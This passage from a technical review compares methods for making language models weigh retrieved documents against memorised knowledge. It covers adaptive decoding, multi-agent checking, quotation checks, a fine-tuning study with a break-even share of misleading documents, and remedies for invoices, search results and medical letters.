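| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, adaptive decoding | 67.7% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, multi-agent | 59.1% | 73.3% |

Adaptive decoding resembles context-aware decoding but varies the weight of the passage based on how uncertain the model is with and without it. In the multi-agent method, one copy of the model checks whether the passage is relevant, another checks whether the answer is faithful to it, and the model can then correct itself. With the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, this method scored 74.3% and 94.1% on DRUID, but the second score comes from only about 17 irrelevant passages.

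Prompting and the multi-agent method were the most stable across passage types. The multi-agent method mainly helped models ignore irrelevant passages and did little to help them use relevant ones.

A stricter instruction requires an exact quotation, which software can search for in the document. If the model claims that the Lyon passage contains the words "The capital of France is Paris", a text search will show that it doesn't. But the search would find the misleading quotation "the capital of France is Nice", so a person or another model still has to check whether a quotation supports the answer.

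Longpre and colleagues tested a version of RoBERTa, an older language model, that can answer only by selecting a span of the passage. After they swapped the names, it almost never gave the memorised answer, but at least 15% of the time it chose neither the original name nor the new one. On news stories this rose to 27%. They examined 40 of these errors and found that in 26 the model had picked an unrelated part of the passage, so searching the passage for the answer would not have caught the mistake.

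### The cost of relying on documents

Uzunoglu and colleagues provide the clearest figures for this cost. In their SFT experiment, every exam question came with eight documents, each a single sentence written by a Gemini model. Each cell in the table gives two accuracies averaged over four fields, the first after training with eight irrelevant documents per question and the second after training with eight relevant ones.

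| Qwen3 model | Helpful documents | No documents | Misleading documents | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.7 → 73.8 | 28.6 → 23.2 | 25.6 → 8.9 | 61% |
| 1.7B | 68.5 → 79.6 | 40.6 → 37.0 | 32.2 → 17.7 | 43% |
| 4B | 81.2 → 87.8 | 54.4 → 49.1 | 39.0 → 22.3 | 28% |
| 8B | 84.1 → 89.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 41.5 → 23.5 | 24% |
| 14B | 86.3 → 89.8 | 64.7 → 58.4 | 43.0 → 28.5 | 19% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows what share of questions would have to come with misleading documents to cancel the benefit, assuming that all the rest come with helpful ones:

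$$\text{break-even share} = \frac{\text{gain with helpful documents}}{\text{gain with helpful documents} + \text{loss with misleading ones}}$$

The 14-billion-parameter model gained 3.5 points and lost 14.5, so the gains and losses cancel when 3.5/18, or 19%, of the documents are misleading. Larger models already use helpful documents well, so they gain less from this training and can tolerate fewer bad documents. Real documents are probably less harmful than these, because the experimenters made all eight misleading sentences point to the same wrong answer.

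When only four of the eight training documents were relevant, the largest model did just as well with helpful documents (89.8%) and better without any documents (62.3% accuracy instead of 58.4%).

The choice of training questions may explain why these results differ from those of Ren and colleagues, whose models knew more after training with background in the prompt. Ren and colleagues trained only on questions that the model had got wrong, where training without the background would have rewarded guessing. Uzunoglu and colleagues used all the questions, including many that the model could have answered from memory and might otherwise have practised recalling.

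Pretraining on longer texts can also weaken a model's recall from memory. Uzunoglu and colleagues pretrained small models on the same number of tokens from books while varying how much text a model could see at once. Accuracy on questions asked without documents was highest at 2,048 tokens and declined with longer texts. The largest model had only 750 million parameters, so the best length could differ for current models.

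### Choosing a remedy

When a model extracts figures from invoices or contracts, it should always follow the document over its memory. Developers can reasonably start by instructing the model to use only the document and checking its quotations against the text. This adds little overhead, and they can drop it at any time. If the model still falls back on its memory, developers who run their own models can try context-aware decoding, though the published gains are largest for older pretrained models. DPO on conflicting passages also works, but it requires training.

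Search results are harder to handle because some will be irrelevant, which makes a fixed adjustment such as α = 1 risky. The multi-agent method handled irrelevant passages best in the *CUB* comparison, but it needs several model calls per answer. Fine-tuning on Li and colleagues' four kinds of prompt adds no computation at answering time, but on Natural Questions the resulting model followed relevant passages well and was still often misled by irrelevant ones.

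A general assistant has to answer both with and without documents. The evidence here favours mixing relevant and irrelevant documents in training, and removing examples whose context only repeats facts the model has already learned. If the assistant must also learn new facts, self-distillation can limit the damage to old ones. A copy-paste head is practical only for developers who are pretraining a model anyway.

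A medical document can contain a dangerous error, and closer copying makes that error more likely to reach the reader. The model's confidence gives only a weak warning. Longpre and colleagues found that T5 was less confident with an altered passage than with the original in 64–74% of cases, where chance would give about 50%. A more direct check runs the model with and without the document, as context-aware decoding does, but shows any disagreement to a person instead of resolving it automatically. For the discharge letter, a pharmacist would see both 5 mg and 50 mg and could ask the doctor which dose was meant.
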